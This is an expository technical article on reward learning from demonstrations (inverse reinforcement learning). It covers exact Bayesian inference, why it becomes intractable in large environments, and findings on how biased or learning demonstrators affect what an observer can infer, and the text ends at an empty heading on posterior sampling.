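# Approximate inference for reward learning in environments too large for exact computation

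## What exact reward inference computes and why it becomes impossible

Reward learning from demonstrations, or inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and looks for behaviour that scores well. An engineer may find it hard to write down how a driver should trade speed against distance to other cars, but easy to record a good driver. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem, which is older than its name, to Rudolf Kalman's work on control theory in 1964 and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover utility functions from choices.

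A machine that only had to repeat the driver's actions could copy them and ignore the reward. Copying stops working on a road the driver never took or in a vehicle that handles differently, but a reward function may still apply in both cases.

### From a reward to behaviour and back

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is weighted by γ^t. In the simplest version of the inverse problem, the observer knows everything except the reward function, and assumes that a few unknown parameters θ determine it. For a car, θ might be the weights on keeping to a target speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions.

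The worth of an action depends on what comes after it. The Q-value of action a in state s is the expected total reward from taking a now and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Bigl[r_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')\Bigr]$$

The unknown Q appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration starts from any guess for Q, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values converge. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 690 sweeps guarantee a thousandfold reduction.

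The observer also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. A perfectly rational demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. That model is brittle, because a single slip gives the true reward a probability of zero. Most work therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions more often:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

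At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random, and as β grows they approach perfect rationality. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses the word "planner" for any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one example, and planning only a few steps ahead is another.

Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards. Write ξ for the demonstration, a sequence of states and actions, and P(θ) for the prior, the probability of each reward before anyone has seen the demonstrator act. The posterior, the probability of each reward afterwards, is

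$$P(\theta\mid\xi)=\frac{P(\theta)\prod_t\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_t\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The transition probabilities do not appear in this formula because, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out, the same transition factors occur in the numerator and denominator and cancel. Exact inference applies the formula directly by solving the decision problem for every candidate reward, multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions, weighting the product by the prior, and dividing by the total over all candidates.

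### A posterior worked by hand

In a simple example, an MDP has one state and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of θ, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal prior probability, and action 2 gives a reward of 0. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Since both actions lead back to the same state, future rewards add the same amount to both Q-values and cancel, so the demonstrator chooses action 1 with probability e^θ/(e^θ + 1).

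| θ | Chance of action 1 | Posterior after seeing action 1 | Posterior after seeing action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Dividing 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 by their sum, 2.11, gives the posterior after action 1. The columns don't sum to exactly 1 because of rounding. Observing action 1 once makes a high θ more likely, but θ is still uncertain.

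Log loss measures how much the observer has learned. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the inference gives to the true reward, so lower is better. Before any observation, each value of θ has probability 1/3 and the log loss is 1.10. One observation lowers it to 1.04, averaged over the three possible true values of θ and both possible actions. If θ were always positive, observing a rational demonstrator would not lower the log loss, because action 1 would be best for every value of θ. This illustrates the finding that a demonstrator's biases and mistakes can be informative.

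### Three computations that blow up

Chan and colleagues could do exact inference in their smallest test problems. These had ten states, two actions, two possible successors for each state and action, and three reward parameters with four possible values each, which makes 4³ = 64 candidate rewards. One sweep of value iteration adds up 40 terms. At 690 sweeps for each of the 64 rewards, planning requires adding up fewer than two million terms, which any computer can do easily.

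Planning is the first step to fail as the environment grows. In the driving simulator that Chan and colleagues also used, each car's state has four coordinates: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. With two cars there are eight coordinates, and dividing each into 20 bins gives 20⁸, or about 26 billion, states. If the driver chose among just 25 combinations of steering and acceleration, one sweep would visit 640 billion state-action pairs, and solving the problem for one candidate reward would take hundreds of sweeps. A third car would multiply the number of states by 160,000.

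Bajgar and colleagues call the need to solve the planning problem repeatedly "a notorious obstacle". They also stress that computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards takes the whole iteration, an asymmetry that several approximations exploit. The single step comes from rearranging the Bellman equation, which gives the expected reward as the Q-value minus the discounted best Q-value at the next state.

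The sum over candidate rewards can grow even when the world stays the same size. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion candidates. The decision problem must be solved separately for each one, so the total computation is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation needed for each solution. If the parameters are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that rarely has a closed form. Markov chain methods avoid the sum because they need only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, but in their basic form they still require solving the decision problem again for each reward they evaluate.

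The Boltzmann formula above divides by a sum over the actions in one state, which has two terms in the small test problems. Many methods for continuous control use a different demonstrator model, in which the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to exp(total reward). The normalising constant is then a sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced. Even in the ten-state problems, two actions with two outcomes each give four branches at every step, so a 30-step demonstration is one of 4³⁰ possible paths, roughly a billion billion. Dynamic programming makes the sum manageable in a small MDP, because paths that meet in a state share the same possible futures, but this generally doesn't work with continuous states and controls. The constant also depends on θ, so it does not cancel in Bayes' rule the way the transition probabilities do.

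### What an approximation costs

Anyone who cannot compute the exact posterior p(θ|ξ) has to report some other distribution q(θ|ξ). An identity gives the price. Suppose nature draws the true reward from the prior and the demonstrator then acts according to the true planner. Fix a demonstration ξ. Given ξ, the true reward is θ with probability p(θ|ξ), so the expected log loss of q is

$$-\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid\xi)\log q(\theta\mid\xi)=-\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid\xi)\log p(\theta\mid\xi)+\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid\xi)\log\frac{p(\theta\mid\xi)}{q(\theta\mid\xi)}$$

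Adding and subtracting the same logarithm is the entire proof. The left-hand sum on the right side is the entropy of the exact posterior, a measure of the uncertainty that remains after perfect inference. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Averaging over demonstrations gives

**expected log loss of q = entropy left by exact inference + expected KL divergence from p to q.**

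The KL term is the approximation gap. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split for policies: the expected log loss of an estimated policy is the entropy of the demonstrator's policy plus the KL divergence between the two policies.

In the hand-worked example, the exact posterior after action 1 has an entropy of 1.07. Suppose an overconfident approximation assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to θ = 0, 1 and 2. It correctly makes θ = 2 the most probable value, but its KL divergence from the exact posterior is 0.18, which is added to the entropy to give an expected log loss of 1.25. That is worse than the 1.10 that would result from ignoring the demonstration. A point estimate, a single best-fitting reward with no statement of uncertainty, gives every other reward a probability of zero, so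 its expected log loss is infinite and studies of point estimates have to use other measures.

Misspecification, a mismatch between how the demonstrator acts and how the inference assumes the demonstrator acts, causes the same kind of gap even if every calculation is exact. Suppose the demonstrator in the example has β = 1 as before, but the observer assumes β = 5, which describes a much more careful person. After action 1 the error is small. After action 2 the observer assigns 99% probability to θ = 0, because a careful person would be unlikely to pass up a reward of 1 or 2, but the correct probability is 56%. Averaged over both actions, the gap is 0.48 and the expected log loss rises from 1.04 to 1.52, which is again worse than the prior.

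Experiments in small environments with exact inference and the correct planner have no gap. Their log loss equals the remaining entropy, as Chan and colleagues note, so it measures only how informative the demonstrator is. In a large environment, an experimenter can measure only the sum of this entropy and the gap. If demonstrator A yields a lower log loss than demonstrator B in a driving simulator, A's behaviour may carry more information about the reward, or the approximation may be more accurate for A. Telling these apart would require the exact posterior, which cannot be computed there. A ranking of demonstrators from small experiments holds in a large environment only if differences in the gap do not outweigh differences in the entropy.

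### Several rewards, one behaviour

The entropy left by exact inference may never fall to zero, however many demonstrations there are. Some ambiguity comes only from a shortage of data. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. Another demonstration with the cup moved would help. Other ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. For example, adding one unit of reward to every action in every state, forever, doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour.

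Cao and colleagues worked out how large this second kind is. They studied an entropy-regularised demonstrator, a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational one who earns a bonus of weight λ for acting unpredictably. Take the demonstrator's policy π as fully known, and pick any number v(s) you like for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the policy π and makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

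$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

A demonstrator's policy does not uniquely determine the reward function. With ten states and two actions, the reward function has 20 numbers, but the policy supplies only one independent probability per state, so one number per state remains free. Observing the same demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to an additive constant.

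*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel in pairs along a trajectory, so the Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. The second, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if a step on ice leads left or right with equal chance, a reward of 1 for each outcome produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right.

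Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any of the compatible rewards can be used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but transferring one to a new environment may cause problems. On dry ground, for example, where the step always leads left, one of those two rewards is twice as large as the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the learned reward can be practically anything wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. This is a worst-case result, and it relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

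If two reward functions produce identical behaviour, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value however much behaviour is observed. Log loss penalises this uncertainty even if resolving it would not change what anyone does. Small experiments reduce the problem by fixing most of the reward function in advance. In the random MDPs of Chan and colleagues, only three states could have nonzero reward.

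### What theory says about large state spaces

When the data fit more than one reward function, one option is to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. In small MDPs, existing algorithms can do this with a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) asked whether extra structure could remove the dependence on the number of states. They assumed a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear functions of known features. This assumption makes ordinary reinforcement learning tractable in enormous state spaces, but learning the feasible set still requires a number of samples of the demonstrator's choices at least proportional to the number of states. This holds even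 if the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and the learner can query any state.

The same three researchers give a short proof in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). Each episode lasts one step. In every state, action 1 gives a reward of θ, the same unknown number between −1 and 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 0. If the demonstrator takes action 1 everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the demonstrator takes action 2 in a single state and action 1 in all the others, θ can be neither positive nor negative, so it must be 0. A learner who has seen only action 1 but has skipped even one state cannot know which case holds. The bound also holds for demonstrators whose suboptimality lies in a known range.

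The difficulty comes more from asking a yes-or-no question, whether a reward belongs to the feasible set, than from the data. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of the best policy under a candidate reward. With S equally likely states, one odd choice adds only θ/S to this shortfall, so overlooking it hardly matters. In their example, a diner likes a muffin (reward 1) slightly better than a cake (0.99), hates the soup (−1), and always eats the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake falls outside the feasible set, as does one that gives the soup 1 and everything else −1, but the shortfall is 0.01 for the first and 2 for the second.

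Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment without using a reward. Given a candidate reward, it then estimates the best achievable total from the exploration data and the demonstrator's total from the demonstrations, and accepts the candidate if the demonstrator's shortfall is below a threshold. In a linear MDP, the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features d, and the amount of exploration with d², but neither depends on the number of states. This is progress, but it doesn't make the search over rewards any easier, because the algorithm judges one candidate at a time and gives no posterior. A small shortfall also doesn't show that a candidate correctly ranks the options the demonstrator never chooses. For example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a shortfall of 0.01, though it reverses the diner's preference between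 cake and soup. The 2024 paper contains no experiments and acknowledges that linear MDPs are too strong an assumption for many real applications.

Later work relaxes the requirement for a good demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how far from optimal they are, and keep only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. Under suitable conditions, including tight limits and behaviour that covers enough of the environment, the demonstrations can identify the rewards of an optimal demonstrator even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The set always includes a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, so a further rule is needed to choose a useful reward. Kim and colleagues extend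 the method to large problems with function approximation and test it in fine-tuning language models, but someone still has to supply the limits.

Belomestny and colleagues have the most precise results for continuous states. They assume an entropy-regularised demonstrator and use least squares to pick one of the rewards compatible with its behaviour. With d state coordinates and Q-values of smoothness k (k = 2 means, roughly, twice differentiable), the squared error of the estimated reward shrinks with the number of observations N as N^(−2k/(2k + d)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can achieve a better one in general. For k = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data with four coordinates, enough to describe one car, and about 1,000 times as much with eight.

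Those rates apply to an estimator that requires the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of the demonstrator's states. Without them, Belomestny and colleagues use a computable version that represents the transitions with p basis functions, which adds error terms. Their bound on the error from the basis functions shrinks as p to the power −k/d. At k = 2, halving the bound takes four times as many basis functions with four coordinates and sixteen times as many with eight.

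## What exact experiments in small environments found

Chan and colleagues compared demonstrators with different biases in environments small enough for exact inference, where log loss measures only how informative each demonstrator is. They expected a perfectly rational demonstrator to be the most informative, and this turned out to be wrong. Three findings come from their experiments, and a fourth from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020):

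1. A biased demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly.
2. An observer who wrongly assumes that a biased demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational can end up worse off than one who keeps the prior.
3. An observer who assumes the right type of bias but the wrong degree often does much better than one who assumes Boltzmann-rationality.
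4. A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than one who has settled into Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

Both studies simulated their demonstrators. An experimenter can't assign a bias to a person or independently check their true reward function.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Psychologists have described a great many biases, often only in words. Chan and colleagues turned eight of them into planners by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For a rational demonstrator, the value of a state is

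$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

| Bias | Part that changes | Effect on the demonstrator | Setting that restores rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | maximum over actions | chooses worse actions some of the time | β → ∞ |
| Illusion of control | transition probabilities | misjudges how predictable outcomes are | n = 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | transition probabilities | overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes | ω = 0 |
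| Prospect | reward | feels large rewards less than proportionally and weighs losses by a factor c | none |
| Extremal | sum of present and future reward | cares about the best moment, not the total | none |
| Myopic discount | discount factor | discounts the future too heavily | γ at its true value |
| Myopic value iteration | number of updates | ignores everything more than h steps away | h → ∞ |
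| Hyperbolic discounting | form of discounting | discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently | none (k = 0 removes discounting) |

A demonstrator with the illusion of control replaces the true transition probabilities with

$$P_n(s'\mid s,a)\propto P(s'\mid s,a)^n$$

When n is large, the demonstrator sees the most likely outcome as certain, and when n is near 0, they see all possible outcomes as equally likely. At n = 0.1, for example, they treat a 90–10 chance as roughly 55–45.

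An optimist shifts probability towards the outcomes that are worth more:

$$P_\omega(s'\mid s,a)\propto P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\omega\,(r_\theta(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s'))}$$

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth 1 more than the other. With ω = 3.16, the optimist believes the better one has a 96% chance of happening. An agent with a negative ω is pessimistic.

The extremal demonstrator's equation is

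$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max\bigl\{r_\theta(s,a,s'),\;(1-\alpha)\,r_\theta(s,a,s')+\alpha V(s')\bigr\}$$

At α = 1 the inner maximum is the larger of the present reward and the best one still to come, so the demonstrator pursues the single highest reward and doesn't care how long it lasts. At α = 0 the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward.

### Finding 1: biased demonstrators can be more informative

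Chan and colleagues generated 20 of the ten-state random MDPs described earlier. They simulated demonstrations of 3, 15 and 30 steps from each of the seven states without a reward, ten times per starting state. They gave the observer the correct planner. With 64 candidate rewards, the log loss before any demonstration is 4.16.

Many bias settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. But with enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than the rational demonstrator, and the advantage grew with the length of the demonstration. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10. A demonstrator with n = 0.1 actually underestimates how predictable the world is, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.

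The comparison behind this ranking favors the biased demonstrators, because Chan and colleagues picked the best setting of each bias after seeing the results, while the rational demonstrator has no settings to choose from. Five of the eight biases include the rational demonstrator as a special or limiting case, so their best settings can hardly do worse than it. For instance, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a very large β is practically rational. The extremal bias is not one of these five, and it still did better than the rational demonstrator.

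Their significance test doesn't settle the matter either. It gave p < 0.001 for every bias except prospect bias, with 806,372 residual degrees of freedom. This is consistent with 806,400 simulated demonstrations (9 planners, 20 MDPs, 64 rewards, 7 starting states and 10 repeats). With that many demonstrations, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, but they all come from the same 20 environments. A fairer test would choose the settings on some MDPs and compare the demonstrators on others. The experiment shows that some degree of most biases helps in these environments, but not whether the degree found in actual people does.

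The second environment was a 5×5 grid based on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which the demonstrator walks over slippery ice. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and each of two goal cells gives one of five rewards from 0 to 4, which makes 25 candidate reward functions. The results closely resembled those from the random MDPs, and in the grid it's possible to see what the biased demonstrators do differently.

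When the far goal is worth 4, a rational demonstrator detours around the hole to reach it, whether the near goal is worth 1 or 0. A myopic demonstrator who looks five steps ahead goes to the near goal if it's worth 1 but not if it's worth 0, so an observer can tell the two cases apart. Optimism has a similar effect. In certain cells next to the hole, a rational demonstrator moves away from the hole whichever goal is more valuable, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the better goal.

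### Why a bias can add information

These examples have a common explanation in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write d(θ) for the policy that planner d produces for the reward parameters θ, and H for entropy. The mutual information between reward and policy is

$$I(\theta;d(\theta))=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid d(\theta))$$

The last term is the expected log loss of an exact observer who sees the whole policy. A demonstration is only a sample from the policy, so it can't contain more information about the reward than the policy does. Therefore, no inference method can lower the expected log loss below the prior's by more than the mutual information.

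The same quantity also equals H(d(θ)) − H(d(θ) | θ). The second term is zero because a planner assigns exactly one policy to each reward, which leaves H(d(θ)). So a planner is informative to the extent that it responds to different rewards with different policies. A rational planner often responds to many rewards with the same policy, because it chooses policies to earn reward and not to convey information about the reward.

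Chan and colleagues prove two propositions about how large the difference can be. Proposition 1 states that in MDPs with any number of states, a rational demonstrator may reveal nothing while some other deterministic demonstrator reveals everything. The proof is a construction:

1. In every state, one particular action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and all other actions give 0.
2. A rational demonstrator takes that action everywhere, whatever θ is. There is only one policy, so the mutual information is zero.
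3. Number all the deterministic policies. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Let θ range from 1 to 1,024.
4. Define a planner that responds to θ with policy number θ. Anyone who sees the policy can look up its number, which is θ.

This planner is a codebook, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it contrived. Proposition 2 concerns a more familiar demonstrator. It states that in some MDPs with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals everything and a rational one nothing:

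1. Action 1 gives a reward of θ, which is one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to any limit. Action 2 gives 0.
2. A rational demonstrator always takes action 1, so again the mutual information is zero.
3. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)).
4. This probability rises strictly with θ, so no two rewards share a policy, and the exact probability identifies θ.

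Both proofs assume that the observer sees the whole policy, but real demonstrations are short. In the codebook example, a three-step demonstration visits at most three of the ten states, so at least 128 of the 1,024 rewards remain possible.

The Boltzmann case is worse. With β = 1, the demonstrator chooses action 1 99.3% of the time if θ is 5 and 99.8% of the time if θ is 6. Over 30 steps, it will most likely choose action 1 every time in either case. For an observer who knows that θ is 5 or 6 and considers them equally likely, those 30 steps reduce the expected log loss only from 0.693 to 0.678. A typical observer would need about 1,200 steps to reach odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the true value if θ is 5, and about 1,700 if θ is 6.

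More mistakes would help, up to a point. With β = 0.4 the two probabilities are 88% and 92%, and about 400 steps are enough if θ is 5. With β = 0.04 the choices are almost random, and about 15,000 steps are needed. The best β for short demonstrations is therefore in the middle, where mistakes are common enough to observe but still depend on the reward. This value changes with the size of the rewards, so the β = 10 that did best in the random MDPs won't necessarily be best elsewhere.

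Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result related to Proposition 2. In any MDP, the full policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than an optimal policy does, and normally less. An optimal policy shows only which actions are best, whereas the frequency of the demonstrator's mistakes also shows how much better they are. They find that noisy comparisons between trajectories have the same advantage over noiseless ones, but warn that this advantage depends heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

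Non-exponential discounting doesn't add to this advantage. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators who discount this way, for example hyperbolically. Their policies determine the reward up to modified forms of potential shaping, which still leaves one free number for each state. If hyperbolic discounting helps, it must be when demonstrations are short or when the comparison is with a demonstrator who never makes mistakes.

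The extra information matters mainly if the reward will be used in a new environment, as in an example Chan and colleagues construct. In the original environment, action 1 is best for every positive θ, so a rational demonstrator reveals nothing. In the new environment, action 1 gives 0, while action 2 gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. Action 2 is worth (2θ − 5)/7 on average, which is positive if θ is 3 or more and negative if it is 2 or less. Other probabilities change this threshold, so choosing correctly for all of them requires the exact value of θ, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's full policy reveals.

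Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between biased and rational demonstrators since 2021, but later work supports the broader idea that imperfect behaviour is useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an optimal demonstrator alongside weaker ones, where the observer knows the most that each weaker one can fall short of optimal. If the optimal demonstrator always takes action 1, the observer learns only that action 1 is at least as good as action 2. If a weaker demonstrator takes action 2 and is known to lose at most 0.1 by it, the observer also learns that action 1 is better by at most 0.1. However, estimating the resulting set of rewards generally takes more data, and the extra information comes from the known limit rather than from a model of the weaker demonstrator's bias, so the result differs substantially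 from Finding 1.

### Finding 2: the wrong model can be worse than the prior

In the next experiment, Chan and colleagues kept the biased demonstrators but had the observer assume that all of them were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In the random MDPs, this wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the type of bias affected it when the observer used the correct model. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstration. Using a wrong model also greatly harmed inference in their driving simulator.

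In the grid, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the goal at the bottom because the one at the top is out of range. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would do that only if the bottom goal was worth nearly as much as the top one, so the observer concludes that it is. Repeating the demonstration makes the observer more certain of this wrong answer, because the demonstrator takes the same route again.

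The harm depends on the β the observer assumes. At β = 0 the observer treats every action as random, and the posterior equals the prior. An observer who could tune β to minimise expected log loss would therefore never do worse than the prior. Finding 2 is about an observer with a fixed β who trusts the demonstrator too much.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how tuning β affects reward inference. They used exact inference on a 10×10 grid with four colours of tile and 1,000 candidate rewards, and reused three of the biases (myopia, extremal and optimism). Their simulated demonstrators were noisy as well as biased. One observer assumed β = 1, another fitted β to demonstrations in which the reward was known, and a third knew the true bias. They scored each observer by regret, the share of the achievable improvement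 over random behaviour that a machine loses by acting on the inferred reward.

Fitting β helped with myopia and the extremal bias. For a demonstrator with both, the regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model, although standard errors of around 0.1 make the last two hard to tell apart. Fitting didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, and for strong optimism every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally badly. Under severe myopia, Boltzmann-rationality matched the behaviour closely for nearly every reward, so the observer couldn't tell which was the true one despite the close fit.

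Ghosal and colleagues also explain why overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a demonstrator makes a mistake that lowers the reward by 1 unit. Under the true reward, the observer's model gives this choice a probability of at most e^(−β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 and 0.00005 for β = 10. An observer with β = 10 therefore nearly rules out the true reward after a single mistake. If the demonstrator is perfect, too low a β makes the observer less certain, but the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones. In a small test with seven people and deliberately slippery controls, a fitted β gave better inference from demonstrations than β = 1.

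Researchers have applied the same remedy to language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and treat the choices as Boltzmann-rational with a single β. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use another language model to estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β towards 0 for the choices that probably do. Even when biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, the trained model preferred unbiased answers more often than it did without the adjustment. Horter and colleagues cite Finding 1 as established and don't test it. Their method is the opposite of the approach that Finding 1 supports, since it discounts biased choices instead of inferring what they reveal.

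Kim and colleagues show that using a separate β for each demonstrator doesn't always solve the problem. They consider a maximum-entropy method that sets each β from the demonstrator's declared shortfall, and construct datasets that come arbitrarily close to determining the optimal demonstrator's rewards. Even on these datasets, the method's error never falls below a fixed amount.

### Finding 3: the right type of bias is often enough

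Finding 1 would be of little use if the observer had to know a bias exactly, so Chan and colleagues gave the observer the right type of bias with the wrong setting. In many cases the log loss was much lower than under the Boltzmann assumption. They also tested observers that assumed the wrong form of myopia. The demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead while the observer assumed a low discount factor, or the reverse. Both mismatches gave better inference than assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

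This is probably because neighbouring values of ω lead to similar choices. In the earlier gamble between two equally likely outcomes, one worth 1 more than the other, a demonstrator with ω = 3.16 believes the better outcome has a 96% chance. An observer who assumes ω = 1 thinks the demonstrator believes 73%, which is wrong but often leads to the same decision. An observer who makes the Boltzmann assumption thinks the demonstrator believes 50%, and may attribute taking the gamble to a strange preference.

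Finding 3 is weaker than it sounds because its baseline is the Boltzmann assumption with β = 10, which could itself do worse than the prior. Beating that baseline doesn't mean that the observer learns more than it would from a rational demonstrator. Chan and colleagues concede that benefiting from a bias still requires a precise model of it.

### Finding 4: learners can reveal more than experts

All the demonstrators so far know their environment and follow a fixed policy. Giles and Chan simulated demonstrators who start out ignorant. Each demonstrator keeps a table of estimated Q-values, initially all zero, and chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities based on the table. After each demonstration, it updates the estimates using the rewards received.

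The observer sees the actions and their outcomes but not the rewards. For each candidate reward, the observer starts with an empty table, computes the probability of the first demonstration, fills in the rewards the learner would have received, updates the table and goes on to the next demonstration. The observer then combines the probabilities using Bayes' rule. The observer never has to solve the MDP, because the learner doesn't solve it either, but must know the learning rule and have watched from the beginning.

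In the simplest example, a demonstrator likes either apples or bananas. Action A usually yields an apple and action B a banana, but each yields the other fruit with probability ε. At ε = 0.5 the actions are equivalent, so an expert has no reason to prefer either one, and its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. A learner doesn't know the actions are equivalent, so after getting an apple, it tends to repeat the action if it likes apples and switch if it likes bananas. The learner's behavior is equally informative at every ε. The expert's behavior is more informative than the learner's when ε is small, but becomes less informative as ε approaches 0.5.

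Giles and Chan then used potential shaping to build an MDP in which four different rewards give an expert the same policy. With β = 5, an observer of a learner still became practically certain of the true reward. The learner's early estimates depend on the individual rewards it receives, and the shaping terms cancel only once it has learned the long-run values.

Results in less artificial environments were mixed. In a 5×5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, learners were more informative than experts at β = 2 and less informative at β = 10. In random MDPs with three to six states, a single demonstration from a learner revealed less than one from an expert, but over a series of demonstrations the learner revealed more in total, usually overtaking the expert within the first 30. An expert repeats much the same demonstration, while a learner reacts to many different experiences. The experts were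 Boltzmann-rational, so Finding 4 compares learners with experts who already make informative mistakes.

Using the wrong model also hurt inference here. In the grid, after 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an expert gave the true reward an average probability only slightly above the prior's 4%, and mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. Log loss would penalize confident errors much more heavily than this measure does. Getting the details of learning wrong mattered less. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ, which sets how far the learner relies on rewards actually received instead of existing estimates. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the true reward got a probability of at least 20% whenever the observer assumed a value between 0 and 0.8. This parallels Finding 3. All these posteriors were exact, and Giles and Chan left approximate inference in larger problems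 to future work.

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) analyze the simplest kind of learning problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. An expert who always picks the best option reveals nothing about how bad the others are, but a learner gives up on a terrible option faster than on a slightly inferior one, so the timing of the choices reveals the size of the difference. The researchers prove that if the learner tries an option n times on average, no observer can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) when estimating its payoff, so halving this limit takes four times as many tries. For two standard learning algorithms, they construct estimators whose error shrinks at this rate.

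Exploration alone, however, is not enough for an observer to learn how much better one option is than another. A learner might try options at random for a fixed period and then commit to the one that appears best. The random choices do not depend on the payoffs, so the observer learns only which option the learner settled on, however long the period lasts.

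## Sampling reward functions from the posterior

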